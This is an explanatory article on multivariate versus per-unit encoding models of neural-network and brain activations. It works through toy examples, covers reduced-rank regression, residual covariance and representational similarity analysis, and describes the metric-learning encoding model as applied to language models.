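# Multivariate and Per-Unit Encoding Models of Neural-Network Representations

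## What does it mean to model one unit or many units at once?

An encoding model is a statistical model that predicts activity inside a neural network from properties of the network's input. Neuroscientists developed the approach for brain recordings, and researchers now apply it to artificial networks with little change. They can fit a separate model to each unit, which is one small part of the network, or fit a single model to many units at once. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about what a network represents, and researchers disagree about how much the choice matters.

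An artificial neural network computes in stages called layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. Each position in that list is a unit. Researchers call a unit a neuron when it is in an MLP block, the part of a language model's layer that transforms each word's vector separately. The input is called the stimulus, and here it is usually a sentence. A feature is a property of the stimulus that the researcher has labelled, such as the tense of its verb. The network receives the sentence without the labels.

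Language models produce an activation vector for every word or word fragment, so a researcher who wants one vector per sentence has to pick a position. In *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2026) took the vector at the closing full stop. Their models process text from left to right, so only the last position has access to the whole sentence.

### Four sentences and two matrices

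The table below gives invented activations for a layer with three units. Each combination of subject number and tense occurs once.

| Sentence | Plural | Past | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog sleeps. | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| The dogs sleep. | 1 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| The dog slept. | 0 | 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| The dogs slept. | 1 | 1 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 0.7 |

The "plural" and "past" columns form the feature matrix X, which has a row for each of the n stimuli and a column for each of the m features. The three unit columns form the activation matrix Y, which has the same n rows and a column for each of the d units. In this example, n is 4, m is 2 and d is 3. Jalouzot and colleagues used about 7,700 sentences and 12 features, and real layers have hundreds or thousands of units.

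Each column of Y holds one unit's activation across all the stimuli, and each row holds the whole population's response to one stimulus. Soto and Ashby (2023), in *Encoding Models in Neuroimaging*, call the column an activity profile and the row an activity pattern. A per-unit model predicts a single column. A joint model is an encoding model whose single fit depends on many columns.

Crossing number with tense also matters. If the set contained only "The dog sleeps" and "The dogs slept", number and tense would always change together, and no analysis could separate their effects.

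### Encoding and decoding

An encoding model predicts the activations Y from the features X. A decoding model, which language-model researchers usually call a probe, predicts a feature from the activations. The most common kind takes a weighted sum of the units and compares it with a threshold. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2019) describes the success of such a decoder as evidence that a region contains some information in a format the decoder can exploit, which is a useful but fairly weak conclusion.

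In the toy layer, for example, a threshold of 0.6 on unit 3 separates singular from plural without error, and a threshold of 1.5 on unit 2 does the same for tense, so the two features are equal by this test. Yet changing the tense of a sentence moves its activation vector by about 4 (in straight-line distance), while changing the number moves it by about 1. Tense organises this layer in the sense that it, much more than number, determines which sentences lie near each other and which lie far apart.

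Decoding can also mislead because, as Jalouzot and colleagues point out, a feature may be decodable only through its correlation with another variable that the model does represent. If the plural sentences in a collection were also longer, a probe for grammatical number might be detecting sentence length. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give a more extreme example from vision. A photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog produce different responses even in the retina, so a decoder could tell them apart there, although the retina does not sort animals into categories. To support a claim about categories, the experimenter has to test the decoder on cats and dogs it was not trained on.

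Encoding models handle correlated variables more directly, because the researcher can include the feature of interest and its suspected confounds in the same model and compare their contributions. This approach does not account for unlabeled confounds.

### Fitting a single unit

For unit 1, an ordinary linear regression has the form

activation = b₀ + b₁ × plural + b₂ × past + error

and the fitting procedure chooses the three coefficients that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. With the numbers in the table, b₀ is 1.1, b₁ is 1.0 and b₂ is 2.8. So a plural subject raises the activation of unit 1 by 1.0 on average, and the past tense raises it by 2.8. The model's predictions for the four sentences are 1.1, 2.1, 3.9 and 4.9, each of them off by 0.1.

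Such a fit is usually scored by R², the share of the unit's variation across stimuli that the model explains. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations from the unit's mean. For unit 1, this is 1 − 0.04/8.88, or 0.995.

This score is badly inflated because three coefficients can fit almost any four data points closely. If the activations were random draws from a normal distribution, R² would still average two thirds. The standard remedy is cross-validation, in which the researcher fits the model on part of the data, scores it on the rest, and repeats this until every part has been used for testing. When the model predicts each sentence after being fitted to the other three, the error rises from 0.1 to 0.4 every time, and R² drops to 0.93. R² on held-out data can also be negative, which happens when the predictions are worse than guessing the mean.

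Real studies hold out larger blocks of data in turn. The brain-imaging study *A non-monotonic code for event probability in the human brain* fitted its models on three of four scanning sessions and tested them on the remaining one, repeated this until each session had been held out, and averaged the scores. Jalouzot and colleagues split their sentences into five blocks. The choice of held-out data also limits what the score can support, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas insist. Testing on held-out sentences from the same artificial grammar supports a claim about sentences of that grammar, but extending the claim to ordinary prose requires further testing.

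Repeating the regression for every unit gives d regressions, which fit into one line of notation:

Y = XB + E

Each column of B contains the coefficients for one unit, E contains the errors, and X gains a column of ones for the intercept b₀. Soto and Ashby write the model for brain scans in the same form, with voxels (the small cubes of tissue that a scanner measures) in place of units. Adding a voxel adds a column of weights but doesn't change the predictors. Soto and Ashby also note that the weights have a unique solution only when there are more stimuli than predictors. When there are fewer, researchers add a constraint, most often through ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients.

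Neuroscientists routinely fit per-unit models on a large scale. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) describes a typical scan as having about 100,000 voxels, each with its own regression.

### Two meanings of "multivariate"

Papers that recommend joint models usually call them multivariate and call per-unit models univariate. These terms are confusing because many people use "multivariate" for regressions with several predictors as well as for those with several outcomes. *"Multiple" and "Multivariate"* (Madadizadeh and Bahariniya, 2026) explains the strict statistical usage for medical researchers. A *multiple* regression has several predictors and one outcome, such as predicting a person's cholesterol from age, body mass index and physical activity. A *multivariate* regression has several outcomes, as when a trial measures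 the effect of one drug on both systolic and diastolic blood pressure.

The regression for unit 1 used two features to predict one unit. It was multivariate in the loose sense of having more than one predictor, but it would still be a per-unit model with a thousand features. Per-unit and joint models differ in how many units they predict at once.

A regression with many predictors can separate correlated features even when it models one unit at a time. In one of their tutorials, Dupré la Tour and colleagues predict brain responses to film clips from labels for the objects and actions on screen. The labels predict activity in areas that handle the meaning of a scene but also, suspiciously, in early visual areas, because what is on screen correlates with how things move. When the researchers add motion features to the same regression, the labels' contribution shrinks to the category-specific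 areas. Each voxel is still fitted separately, so the need to separate correlated features does not by itself justify a joint model over units.

Dupré la Tour and colleagues call their combined regression a "joint model" because it joins several sets of features. In what follows, "joint" means modeling many units at once. The most developed joint method for language models, the metric-learning encoding model, predicts distances between activation vectors instead of the activations themselves.

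### Local and distributed representation

The expectation that a population of units can show something its individual members do not goes back to connectionism, the movement in cognitive science that set out in the 1980s to model thought with networks of simple units. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, gave the definitions that people still use. In a local representation, each entity has its own unit. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units represents each entity, and each unit helps represent many entities. Fifty units that all signaled only the past tense would be redundant rather than distributed, because none of them would help represent anything else.

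In the chapter's main example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If each animal has its own unit, the obvious way to store this fact is to change the chimpanzee unit's connections, which leaves the gorilla unit as it was unless some further mechanism updates it too. If both animals are similar patterns over the same units, changing the connections for one also changes the effects of the other, so the network generalises without a further mechanism. In Hinton and colleagues' view, different modules would still handle different kinds of thing, making the scheme "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

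The definitions also apply to features, but whether a layer counts as local or distributed depends on what the researcher has chosen to label. Hinton and colleagues had entities such as chimpanzees in mind, and they described each active unit as standing for a "microfeature" of the entity. A code can therefore be distributed with respect to whole items and local with respect to their properties. In the toy layer, the sentence "The dogs slept" is a pattern over three units, but unit 2 carries only tense, while unit 1 mixes tense with number. One feature can have a dedicated unit and also a share in mixed ones, as tense does here. For features, a distributed representation is a code in which a pattern over many units carries the feature, and each of those units may carry other features as well. Later work on superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units, gives a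 reason to expect such mixing.

Hinton and colleagues also acknowledged that the distinction between local and distributed representations can be unclear. In a network with one unit per concept, activity often spreads from that unit to its neighbours, so many units are active in either scheme. The main remaining difference is that the local network has a single unit that serves as a handle for the concept. This complicates analysis, because a large response across the population does not rule out a single unit that carries the same information.

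### The case for fitting units together

According to Jalouzot and colleagues, encoding models that fit each unit independently can miss information that exists only in the distributed geometry of a population. *How can deep learning advance computational modeling of sensory information processing?* (2018) makes a similar point about brain recordings, and adds that fitting a separate model for every channel creates a multiple-comparisons problem, since with enough tests some will succeed by chance. If a feature shifts each of 1,000 units by 0.05, the shift may be too small to stand out in any one regression, but the whole activation vector moves by 0.05 × √1000, or about 1.6. Whether a particular joint model detects this movement depends on how far the vectors move for other reasons.

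Kriegeskorte and Douglas also identify two statistical disadvantages of fitting each unit separately. Such fits don't pool the evidence from many noisy responses, and they ignore the noise that neighbouring responses share. These arguments come from brain scanning and are somewhat weaker for an artificial network, which returns the same activations every time it processes the same sentence if any deliberate randomness is switched off. The remaining variation comes from properties of the sentence that nobody labelled, and units can share that variation too.

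However, exact predictions of every column of Y would determine the full geometry, because the squared distance between two activation vectors is the sum, over units, of the squared differences in activation. The population therefore contains nothing that is absent from the columns taken together. *Representational models* (Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, 2017) accordingly treats the tuning of single responses and the dissimilarities between population responses as complementary views of the same data. Even the 2018 paper acknowledges that researchers can sometimes invert a set of channel-by-channel models to recover multivariate information. The joint view can also miss things. Jalouzot and colleagues warn that a small, localised mechanism could compute a feature perfectly and still leave only a weak trace in the layer as a whole.

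So the unresolved dispute is about whether, in practice, a joint fit finds things that separate per-unit fits miss. Per-unit models have a limited number of stimuli to learn from and usually assume that effects add up linearly, and analysts tend to set aside the units that score badly on their own.

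## Does putting all units into one regression change the answer?

With ordinary least squares, fitting all d units in one regression gives exactly the same coefficients as fitting d separate regressions. This tends to surprise newcomers, because the joint fit seems to use far more data.

The joint fit looks for the coefficient matrix B that makes the sum of squared errors over the whole activation matrix Y as small as possible. The solution is

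B̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

where the hat marks an estimate. Only the last factor contains activations, and matrix multiplication treats its columns one at a time. The column of B̂ for unit 1 therefore depends on the activations of unit 1 and on nothing else in Y. Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, a tutorial for neuroscientists, give both this formula and a version that works through Y column by column. The total squared error is a sum with one term per unit, and the coefficients of unit 1 appear only in unit 1's term, so adjusting them can't improve or spoil the fit to any other unit.

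For the toy layer of three units, the joint fit gives this matrix:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Plural | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Past | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

The first column contains the same three numbers as the separate regression for unit 1, and it would stay the same if the layer had a thousand more units.

Ridge regression behaves the same way. Its solution is (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. For a given λ, each column of the solution again depends on only one unit. But if the researcher picks a single λ by its average score across the layer, the units influence each other's fits a little, because the chosen λ may not be the one that suits each unit best.

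Correlated errors might seem to offer a way out. If units 1 and 2 tend to err together, the error in one says something about the error in the other. *Large multi-response linear regression estimation based on low-rank pre-smoothing* (2024) sets out the standard model for this case, in which errors are independent from one observation to the next but have a covariance matrix Σ across outcomes. The best fit under normally distributed errors then weights the errors by the inverse of Σ, and it has to satisfy

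Xᵀ(Y − XB)Σ⁻¹ = 0

Multiplying both sides by Σ removes it from the equation, which leaves ordinary least squares. The economist Arnold Zellner showed in 1962 that a joint fit helps only when the errors are correlated and the equations have different predictors. Encoding studies usually give every unit the same feature list, so they don't meet the second condition. A study would meet it if, for example, the researcher included tense as a predictor only for units that seemed to respond to it.

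So a joint model of activations needs some further ingredient before it can give a different answer. It can restrict the coefficients across units, or it can use the residual covariance for something other than estimating them. (Predicting distances between activation vectors in place of the activations is another departure.)

### Making units share components

Reduced-rank regression restricts the coefficients by requiring all units to respond to the features through a few common components. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its columns. A coefficient matrix of rank r factors as

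B = UVᵀ

where each of the r columns of U is a weighted combination of features, and V records how strongly each unit responds to each combination. With 50 predictors and 50 units, an unrestricted B has 2,500 entries, whereas U and V have 200 between them at rank 2.

As Wu and Pillow explain, the researcher first computes the ordinary least-squares predictions XB̂, then finds the r directions in activation space along which these predictions vary most, and discards the part of the fit that lies outside them. The units now affect one another because they all help determine which directions are kept.

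In the toy layer, a model restricted to a single component predicts almost as well as before, but its plural coefficient is wrong for every unit. After subtracting each unit's mean, the component keeps about 97% of the variance in the predictions. It is mostly tense, and it captures number only to the extent that number goes along with tense. The plural coefficient falls from 1.0 to 0.5 for unit 1, and from 0.2 to 0.006 for unit 3, which responds only to number. For unit 2, which does not respond to number, the coefficient becomes 0.5.

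Which components survive also depends on the stimuli. Wu and Pillow point out that reduced-rank regression ranks a component by the variance it explains, which is the squared strength of its effect multiplied by the variance of the input that drives it. A yes-or-no feature has a variance of 0.25 if it holds for half the sentences, but only about 0.02 if it holds for 2% of them. The rare feature's effect would have to be about 3.6 times as large for the two to rank equally.

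Sharing components across units improves prediction when the data are too noisy to support separate estimates and the units have components in common. Wu and Pillow predicted the activity of 37 neurons in monkey visual area V2 from 111 neurons in V1. Without a ridge penalty, held-out accuracy peaked at rank 4, and further components only added error. With the penalty, accuracy was higher at every rank and continued to rise up to rank 7. The apparent number of components therefore depended partly on noise in the estimates, and I'd be wary of treating any such number as a property of the brain area.

 

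There are also softer ways to share information across units. In 1997, Leo Breiman and Jerome Friedman proposed fitting each outcome separately, then adjusting its predictions using the predictions for the others. This helps to the extent that the outcomes have predictable variation in common. A group penalty instead penalizes all of a feature's coefficients together, so the feature is either kept or dropped for the whole layer. It can keep a feature whose coefficients are all too small to be kept if penalized separately. This suits a feature that is spread over many units, but works poorly for one that has a single dedicated unit.

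### Using what the residuals have in common

The residual covariance drops out when the aim is to estimate coefficients, but it matters a great deal when the aim is to tell whether a feature has shifted the population. Take two units:

- A = feature + n + private noise
- B = n + private noise

The feature is 0 or 1. The shared disturbance n has a variance of 1, and each unit's private noise has a variance of 0.01. Separate regressions with plenty of data give A a coefficient of 1 and B a coefficient of 0, and both are correct.

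For unit A alone, the squared signal-to-noise ratio is the squared shift divided by the residual variance, or 1/1.01, which is about 1. For B alone, the ratio is 0 because the feature does not shift B. But B consists almost entirely of n, the shared noise that obscures the feature in A. Subtracting B from A cancels n and keeps the shift of 1. The only remaining noise is the two private terms, which have a total variance of 0.02, so the ratio for A − B is 1/0.02, or 50.

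The general formula is δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, where δ is the vector of shifts, here (1, 0), and Σ is the residual covariance matrix, here with 1.01 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. It gives 50.2, slightly better than plain subtraction, because the best combination is A − 0.99B rather than A − B. The square root of this quantity is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far apart two means are relative to the scatter in that direction. If the noise is normal and both feature values are equally common, a threshold on A alone misclassifies about 31% of stimuli, while a threshold on the best combination misclassifies about one in 5,000.

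Shared noise can also make a population less informative than it looks. Suppose that 1,000 units each equal the feature plus the same noise n plus private noise, and that each has a ratio of about 1. An analyst who assumed the units' noise was independent would add up the ratios and get about 990 for the population. The true figure is still about 1, because averaging the units removes the private noise but not n.

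Multivariate analysis of variance (MANOVA) uses the same idea in a significance test of whether a feature shifts the mean activation vector in any direction, relative to the residual scatter in that direction. For a feature with two values, it tests whether the Mahalanobis distance between the two means is larger than chance would produce. The test needs no new regression, because the residuals of the separate fits, put side by side, are enough to estimate Σ.

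Σ is hard to estimate well because a layer with 768 units has 295,296 distinct variances and covariances. With fewer stimuli than units, the estimated matrix has no inverse, because some combinations of units show no residual variation in that sample. Those combinations would appear to separate the feature values perfectly but then fail on new sentences. Researchers therefore shrink the estimated covariances towards zero, or reduce the number of dimensions first, and score the result on held-out data. The method also assumes the same scatter for all stimuli, and the exact significance levels assume that the scatter is normally distributed.

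Wu and Pillow built a version of reduced-rank regression that takes the noise covariance Σ into account, which changes the coefficients once the rank is limited. In simulations, its advantage over the standard version grew as the noise became more uneven across directions. On the V1 and V2 recordings, it helped only above rank 3, and by less than the ridge penalty did. They suspect that limited data gave them a poor estimate of Σ.

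### Encoding coefficients and readout weights

Unit B has an encoding coefficient of 0, meaning that B doesn't change when the feature changes. Its readout weight is −0.99, which is the weight a decoder should give B to recover the feature from the population. Both numbers are correct, but people make mistakes when they interpret one as if it were the other.

Stefan Haufe and colleagues pointed out this confusion in brain imaging in 2014. Researchers had been reading maps of decoder weights as maps of where the brain responds to a stimulus. A map of decoder weights would mark B almost as strongly as A. Haufe and colleagues also proposed correcting a linear decoder's weights by multiplying them by the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example, this changes B's weight to 0 and attributes all of the response to A.

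The opposite mistake is to fit separate encoding models and keep only the units with large coefficients for decoding. That would remove B, and the squared ratio would fall from 50 to 1. Per-unit analysis can lose information this way, but the loss comes from the selection step. The separate regressions had estimated everything correctly, and their residuals contained the correlation between A and B.

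Whether B "represents" the feature depends partly on how the word is defined. B is independent of the feature, so it provides no information about it on its own. It seems most sensible to say that A responds to the feature and that B helps decode it when both units are observed.

### What counts as noise in a deterministic network

In brain research, n could be a fluctuation in attention or blood flow that affects many recording sites at once. Soto and Ashby note that encoding models that include noise commonly assume it is independent and identically distributed across channels, their term for groups of similarly tuned neurons. B could never help if that assumption held.

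A language model has no such fluctuations, so the residuals of its encoding models come from unlabelled content in the stimuli and from any effects of the listed features that the linear formula cannot express. In the example, the feature might be tense and n might be sentence length. A would respond to both, and B only to length. The "private noise" would then be unlabelled content that affects only one of the units.

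A researcher who suspects sentence length can measure it and add it to the regression. A's residual variance then drops from 1.01 to 0.01, and its squared ratio rises to 100 even without B. This is twice the joint analysis's value, because B was only an imperfect stand-in for length. Holding length constant across the sentences would work equally well. A joint test is therefore most useful for content that nobody has thought of or knows how to label.

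The residual covariance Σ therefore depends on the stimulus set as well as the network. Sentences from the web vary in many more unlabelled ways than sentences from a small artificial grammar, so the same layer can have very different residual covariances on the two sets. A Mahalanobis distance measured on one set may not hold on the other. If the unlabelled content is correlated with a labelled feature, the coefficients are also biased. The bias is the same in the joint and separate fits because both give the same coefficients.

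### What sharing has gained on brain recordings

Most of the evidence on shared components comes from neuroscience. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2024) make the cleanest comparison in *Component encoding*. They modelled brain scans of 10 people listening to 165 natural sounds, a total of 11,065 voxels. Their predictors were 40 summary dimensions from a neural network trained on audio. Fitting a separate model to each voxel requires 442,600 weights, while their component encoding model, which sends the predictors through six shared components, has about 66,600.

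Skrill and Norman-Haignere divided the data into two artificial experiments with different people and different sounds, then predicted each group's responses to the sounds included only in the other group's experiment. The component model outperformed the separate voxel models. A looser version, whose components could include structure that the audio features could not predict, did better still. But the looser version can learn about a sound from the other group's responses to it, which a pure encoding model cannot do, so the strict version is the fairer test of sharing. They plot the accuracies and state only their order, so the size of the gain is hard to determine.

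Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, applied reduced-rank regression to 13,733 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex. The mice turned a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen, and the model predicted each neuron's activity from eight variables, such as the side of the image, the animal's choice and the movement of its whiskers. Each variable's effect could change over 100 time steps. Posani and colleagues built every time course from five shared patterns instead of estimating 100 coefficients per variable and neuron. They report a reduction in parameters of around 100-fold, but their own formula gives about 20-fold, from about 11 million to 550,000.

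The model explained 16% of the variance in held-out single trials on average, which was 6.4 percentage points more than predicting each neuron's average response to the task condition. That gain does not measure the benefit of sharing, because a separate regression for each neuron would also use the trial-by-trial variables. For the comparison with unrestricted regression, the paper gives a histogram of differences but no average. The sharing is also mild, because neurons have time courses in common but each has its own loadings for all eight variables. The model therefore does not push neurons towards responding to the same variables.

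In the Zuckerman Institute's announcement of the study's publication in *Nature*, *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, co-senior author Stefano Fusi criticises neuroscience for "discarding all neurons whose responses could not be understood". The preprint's analyses of selectivity and population geometry do a milder version of this, leaving out neurons for which the model improved on the average response by less than 0.015 in R². This threshold excludes noisy recordings, but it would also exclude a neuron like unit B.

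Hari, Binhuraib and colleagues (2026) found much larger differences in *Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension*. They used three stories to divide each of eight listeners' brain activity into 100 components, trained encoding models on 22 others, and tested them on one more. Features from a language model predicted the auditory component with a mean correlation of about 0.59 and the language component with about 0.52. Predictions for individual voxels in the same networks were far weaker.

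The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because a component pools many voxels and so averages away much of their noise. Each component also gets its own ridge regression, so the equivalence from the start of this section applies here too. A component is a fixed weighted sum of voxels, so with the same penalty its coefficients are the same weighted sum of the voxels' coefficients. The higher correlations therefore reflect an easier target more than a better fit. Averaging the voxels in a standard anatomical region worked about as well for the auditory and visual networks. Components did better than these averages in the language network, whose location varies from person to person.

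Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, predicted brain responses from language-model activations. Across three datasets, they matched the accuracy of full ridge regression with 1–3% of the activation dimensions, and often exceeded it. In recordings from 1,330 electrodes during a podcast, the average rank required was 20. Using the directions of greatest variance in the activations, chosen without the brain data, generally took hundreds of dimensions. The restriction therefore worked because the brain responses guided it. But Paris and Finn included only recording sites that the full ridge model already predicted better than chance, so they could not have found sites that only a joint model can predict.

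The gains from pooling units are probably smaller inside a language model than in brain studies, where noisy measurements, few stimuli and sometimes thousands of predictors make pooling most useful. With a data set like that of Jalouzot and colleagues, a regression for one unit has hundreds of sentences per coefficient. Their 12 features also limit the coefficient matrix to rank 12, even without a rank restriction and however many units the layer has. This leaves little estimation error for shared components to remove, so the residual covariance is a more promising place to look for information that separate regressions don't use.

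## How does a joint model of distances work?

The metric-learning encoding model (MLEM) uses the features on which two stimuli differ to predict the distance between them in a layer's activation space. Every unit contributes to every distance, so one fit covers the whole layer. Most of the method's parts come from representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists use to compare brain recordings with models.

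### Comparing distances without learning weights

RSA starts with the distance between the activation vectors of every pair of stimuli. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the matrix of these distances as capturing which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasises and which it plays down. The four sentences of the toy layer make six pairs. The squared Euclidean distance for each pair is the sum of the squared differences in activation over the three units. The six distances are as follows.

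| Pair | Number differs | Tense differs | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog sleeps / The dogs sleep | 1 | 0 | 1.48 |
| The dog slept / The dogs slept | 1 | 0 | 0.68 |
| The dog sleeps / The dog slept | 0 | 1 | 18.00 |
| The dogs sleep / The dogs slept | 0 | 1 | 15.76 |
| The dog sleeps / The dogs slept | 1 | 1 | 23.48 |
| The dogs sleep / The dog slept | 1 | 1 | 12.28 |

The researcher then computes the distances a hypothesis predicts and correlates them with the measured ones. The two sets of distances only need to come from the same stimuli, so this procedure can also compare a layer with a brain region or with people's similarity judgements.

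Classical RSA has no weights to learn. The hypothesis that number and tense matter equally predicts a squared distance of 1 for pairs that differ in one feature and 2 for pairs that differ in both, and these predictions correlate at 0.50 with the measured values. Predictions from tense alone correlate at 0.92. Predictions from number alone correlate at −0.42, even though changing the number always moves the activation vector. The correlation is negative because the only pairs that share a number are the two that differ only in tense, and tense puts them far apart. Testing features one at a time can therefore make a feature look irrelevant, or even negatively related to distance, when a stronger feature also affects the activations.

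Working with distances also has the drawback that the distance matrix abstracts from the roles of individual neurons, as *Statistical inference on representational geometries* notes. Rotating the whole activation space changes what every unit does but leaves all the distances unchanged.

### Giving each feature a weight

Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and Mur (2016), in *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics*, estimated the weights from data. They used 96 photographs of objects, which volunteers had described with category labels such as "mammal" and visual features such as "eye" or "circular". After checking and merging, 114 labels and 120 visual features remained. Each of these gave a distance matrix with an entry for every pair of photographs. The entry was 1 (in nearly all cases) if the description applied to only one photograph in the pair, and 0 otherwise. Jozwik and colleagues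 then looked for the weighted sum of these matrices that best matched the distances between response patterns in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects.

They avoided fitting a separate regression for each voxel because they had over 100 predictors and only 96 photographs. Using one weight per feature for the whole region requires far fewer parameters, but it is less flexible because it can stretch the feature space along its existing axes but cannot shear it or stretch it along oblique ones.

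The 96 photographs make 4,560 pairs, but these are far from independent because each photograph appears in 95 of them. Jozwik and colleagues therefore held out eight photographs at a time and predicted every distance that involved them. Fitted weights improved all three of their models of people's similarity judgements (categories, visual features and the two combined). For the brain region, none of the three did significantly better with fitted weights than with equal ones.

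They required the weights to be zero or more, following *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, which combined as many as 31 candidate representations this way. *Feature-reweighted representational similarity analysis* (Kaniuth and Hebart, 2021) dropped this constraint in its main analyses and used ridge regression. Its features are the units of three image-recognition networks, and each unit gets a weight. Reweighting significantly improved the match with brain scans or similarity judgements in 119 of 168 comparisons on held-out images, and significantly worsened it in 8.

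Ridge regression can predict impossible values. Kaniuth and Hebart predict correlations, and they clip any prediction below −1 or above 1. For distances, negative weights cause the problem. A weight of −1 for number and 3 for tense would put two sentences that differ only in number at a squared distance of −1. No arrangement of points can produce that, so these weights wouldn't describe a geometry, even if they predicted well on average.

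### The metric-learning encoding model

An MLEM requires the weights to define a distance. Starting from labelled stimuli and their activation vectors in one layer, the researcher takes four steps:

1. Compute the distance between the activation vectors of each pair of stimuli.
2. Write down a difference vector Δ for each pair, with one entry per feature. The entry for a feature such as tense is 0 if the two stimuli agree and 1 if they don't. For a numerical feature such as word frequency, it can be the absolute difference.
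3. Find the matrix W for which the predicted distances √(ΔᵀWΔ) best match the measured ones.
4. Shuffle one feature at a time on held-out stimuli, and record how much worse the predictions become.

W has a row and a column for each feature. If it is diagonal, the formula reduces to a weighted sum, and the predicted squared distance is

w₁Δ₁² + w₂Δ₂² + … + wₘΔₘ²

Ordinary least squares on the six toy pairs gives number a weight of 1.05 and tense a weight of 16.85. Their square roots, about 1.0 and 4.1, are close to the distances by which the two features move the activation vector. The predictions correlate with the measured squared distances at 0.92, no better than tense alone to two decimals, but number, which correlated negatively with the distances on its own, now has a positive weight. A full W also has off-diagonal entries, which raise or lower the predicted distance when two particular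 features differ together.

W has to be positive definite, meaning that ΔᵀWΔ is above zero for every nonzero Δ. If W is diagonal, this means that all its weights are positive. The square root of ΔᵀWΔ is then a true distance for any positive definite W, diagonal or not. It obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two stimuli is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

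With a full W and three or more features, positive definiteness no longer guarantees that the predicted distances satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose W has 1s on its diagonal, −0.9 for features 1 and 2, −0.9 for features 2 and 3, and 0.9 for features 1 and 3. This matrix is positive definite. Let stimulus A have none of the features, B have features 1 and 2, and C have features 1 and 3. The predicted distance from A to C is 1.95, but the distances from A to B and from B to C add up to only 0.89. The inequality can fail because the entries of Δ record whether two stimuli differ on a feature but not in which direction, and the usual proof depends on the direction.

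### How the fitting has changed

The first version of the method, from February 2024, used squared distances and a diagonal W. The predictions are then linear in the weights, so the researcher can fit them by ridge regression with the added condition that no weight is negative. This means minimising

Σ (D² − Σₖ wₖΔₖ²)² + λ Σₖ wₖ², with every wₖ ≥ 0

where the outer sum in the first term runs over pairs and D is the measured distance. The problem has no misleading local minima. A weight can come out at exactly zero, in which case two stimuli that differ only on that feature have a predicted distance of zero.

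In a conference version, *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025) kept the diagonal W and fitted the weights by non-negative least squares. They measured importance by the loss of Spearman correlation, which compares the rank orders of the predicted and measured distances.

In their 2026 comparison of language models, Jalouzot and colleagues made the Spearman correlation the target of the fit as well, reasoning that the absolute scale of activations is arbitrary. They used unsquared distances, although squaring would not change the ranks. They also fitted a full W, which has 78 free entries for their 12 features, whereas a diagonal W has 12.

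This makes the fitting harder, because a small change in W usually leaves all the ranks unchanged. The slope of the score is then zero, so gradient descent, which improves a model by following the slope, cannot improve W. Jalouzot and colleagues therefore used a smooth approximation to ranking published by Mathieu Blondel and colleagues in 2020. To keep W positive definite, they wrote it as LLᵀ, where L is a matrix with zeros above its diagonal (a Cholesky parameterisation). The optimiser can then adjust L freely, because the predicted squared distance is the squared length of LᵀΔ, which cannot be negative. Their 7,700 or so sentences make nearly 30 million pairs, and they trained on batches of them.

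The 2026 procedure has no formula for its solution, and different starting points can in principle lead to different answers. Doubling every entry of W does not change any of the ranks, so the absolute sizes of the weights have no meaning.

Across 43 language models, the correlation on held-out sentences was around 0.2 in the earliest and latest layers and peaked at 0.5 to 0.7 in the middle ones. Even at the peak, the listed features leave much of the ordering unexplained. Jalouzot and colleagues also tried joining the vectors of all the words in a sentence, but the distances then depended mostly on which particular words the sentences contained, so they went back to using the vector at the full stop.

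### Importance by shuffling

The weights are a poor guide to which features matter most, since they depend on how the researcher has coded the features. Measuring word frequency on a scale with numbers ten times as large would divide its weight by 100 in an unpenalised fit to squared distances, without changing a single prediction. MLEM studies therefore report permutation importance:

importance of feature k = score on held-out data − average score after shuffling feature k

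The researcher keeps the fitted W, randomly shuffles the values of feature k across the held-out stimuli, recomputes the predicted distances and scores them again. In the 2026 version, Jalouzot and colleagues shuffle the feature's distance matrix, and do the same for interactions between two features. They prefer this measure to the raw weights because it is less sensitive to scaling and correlations between features, though they still balanced their sentences to keep those correlations low.

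In the toy layer, tense has an importance of 0.93 and number 0.002. The score here is the ordinary correlation with the squared distances, averaged over all ways of reassigning the labels and computed on the same four sentences that set the weights. Tense moves the activation vector about four times as far as number does, and its weight is 16 times as large, but its importance is more than 400 times as large. Number adds so little to the distances that scrambling its labels hardly affects their overall pattern. A feature with low importance can still shift the layer reliably, as number does in unit 3, which responds only to number.

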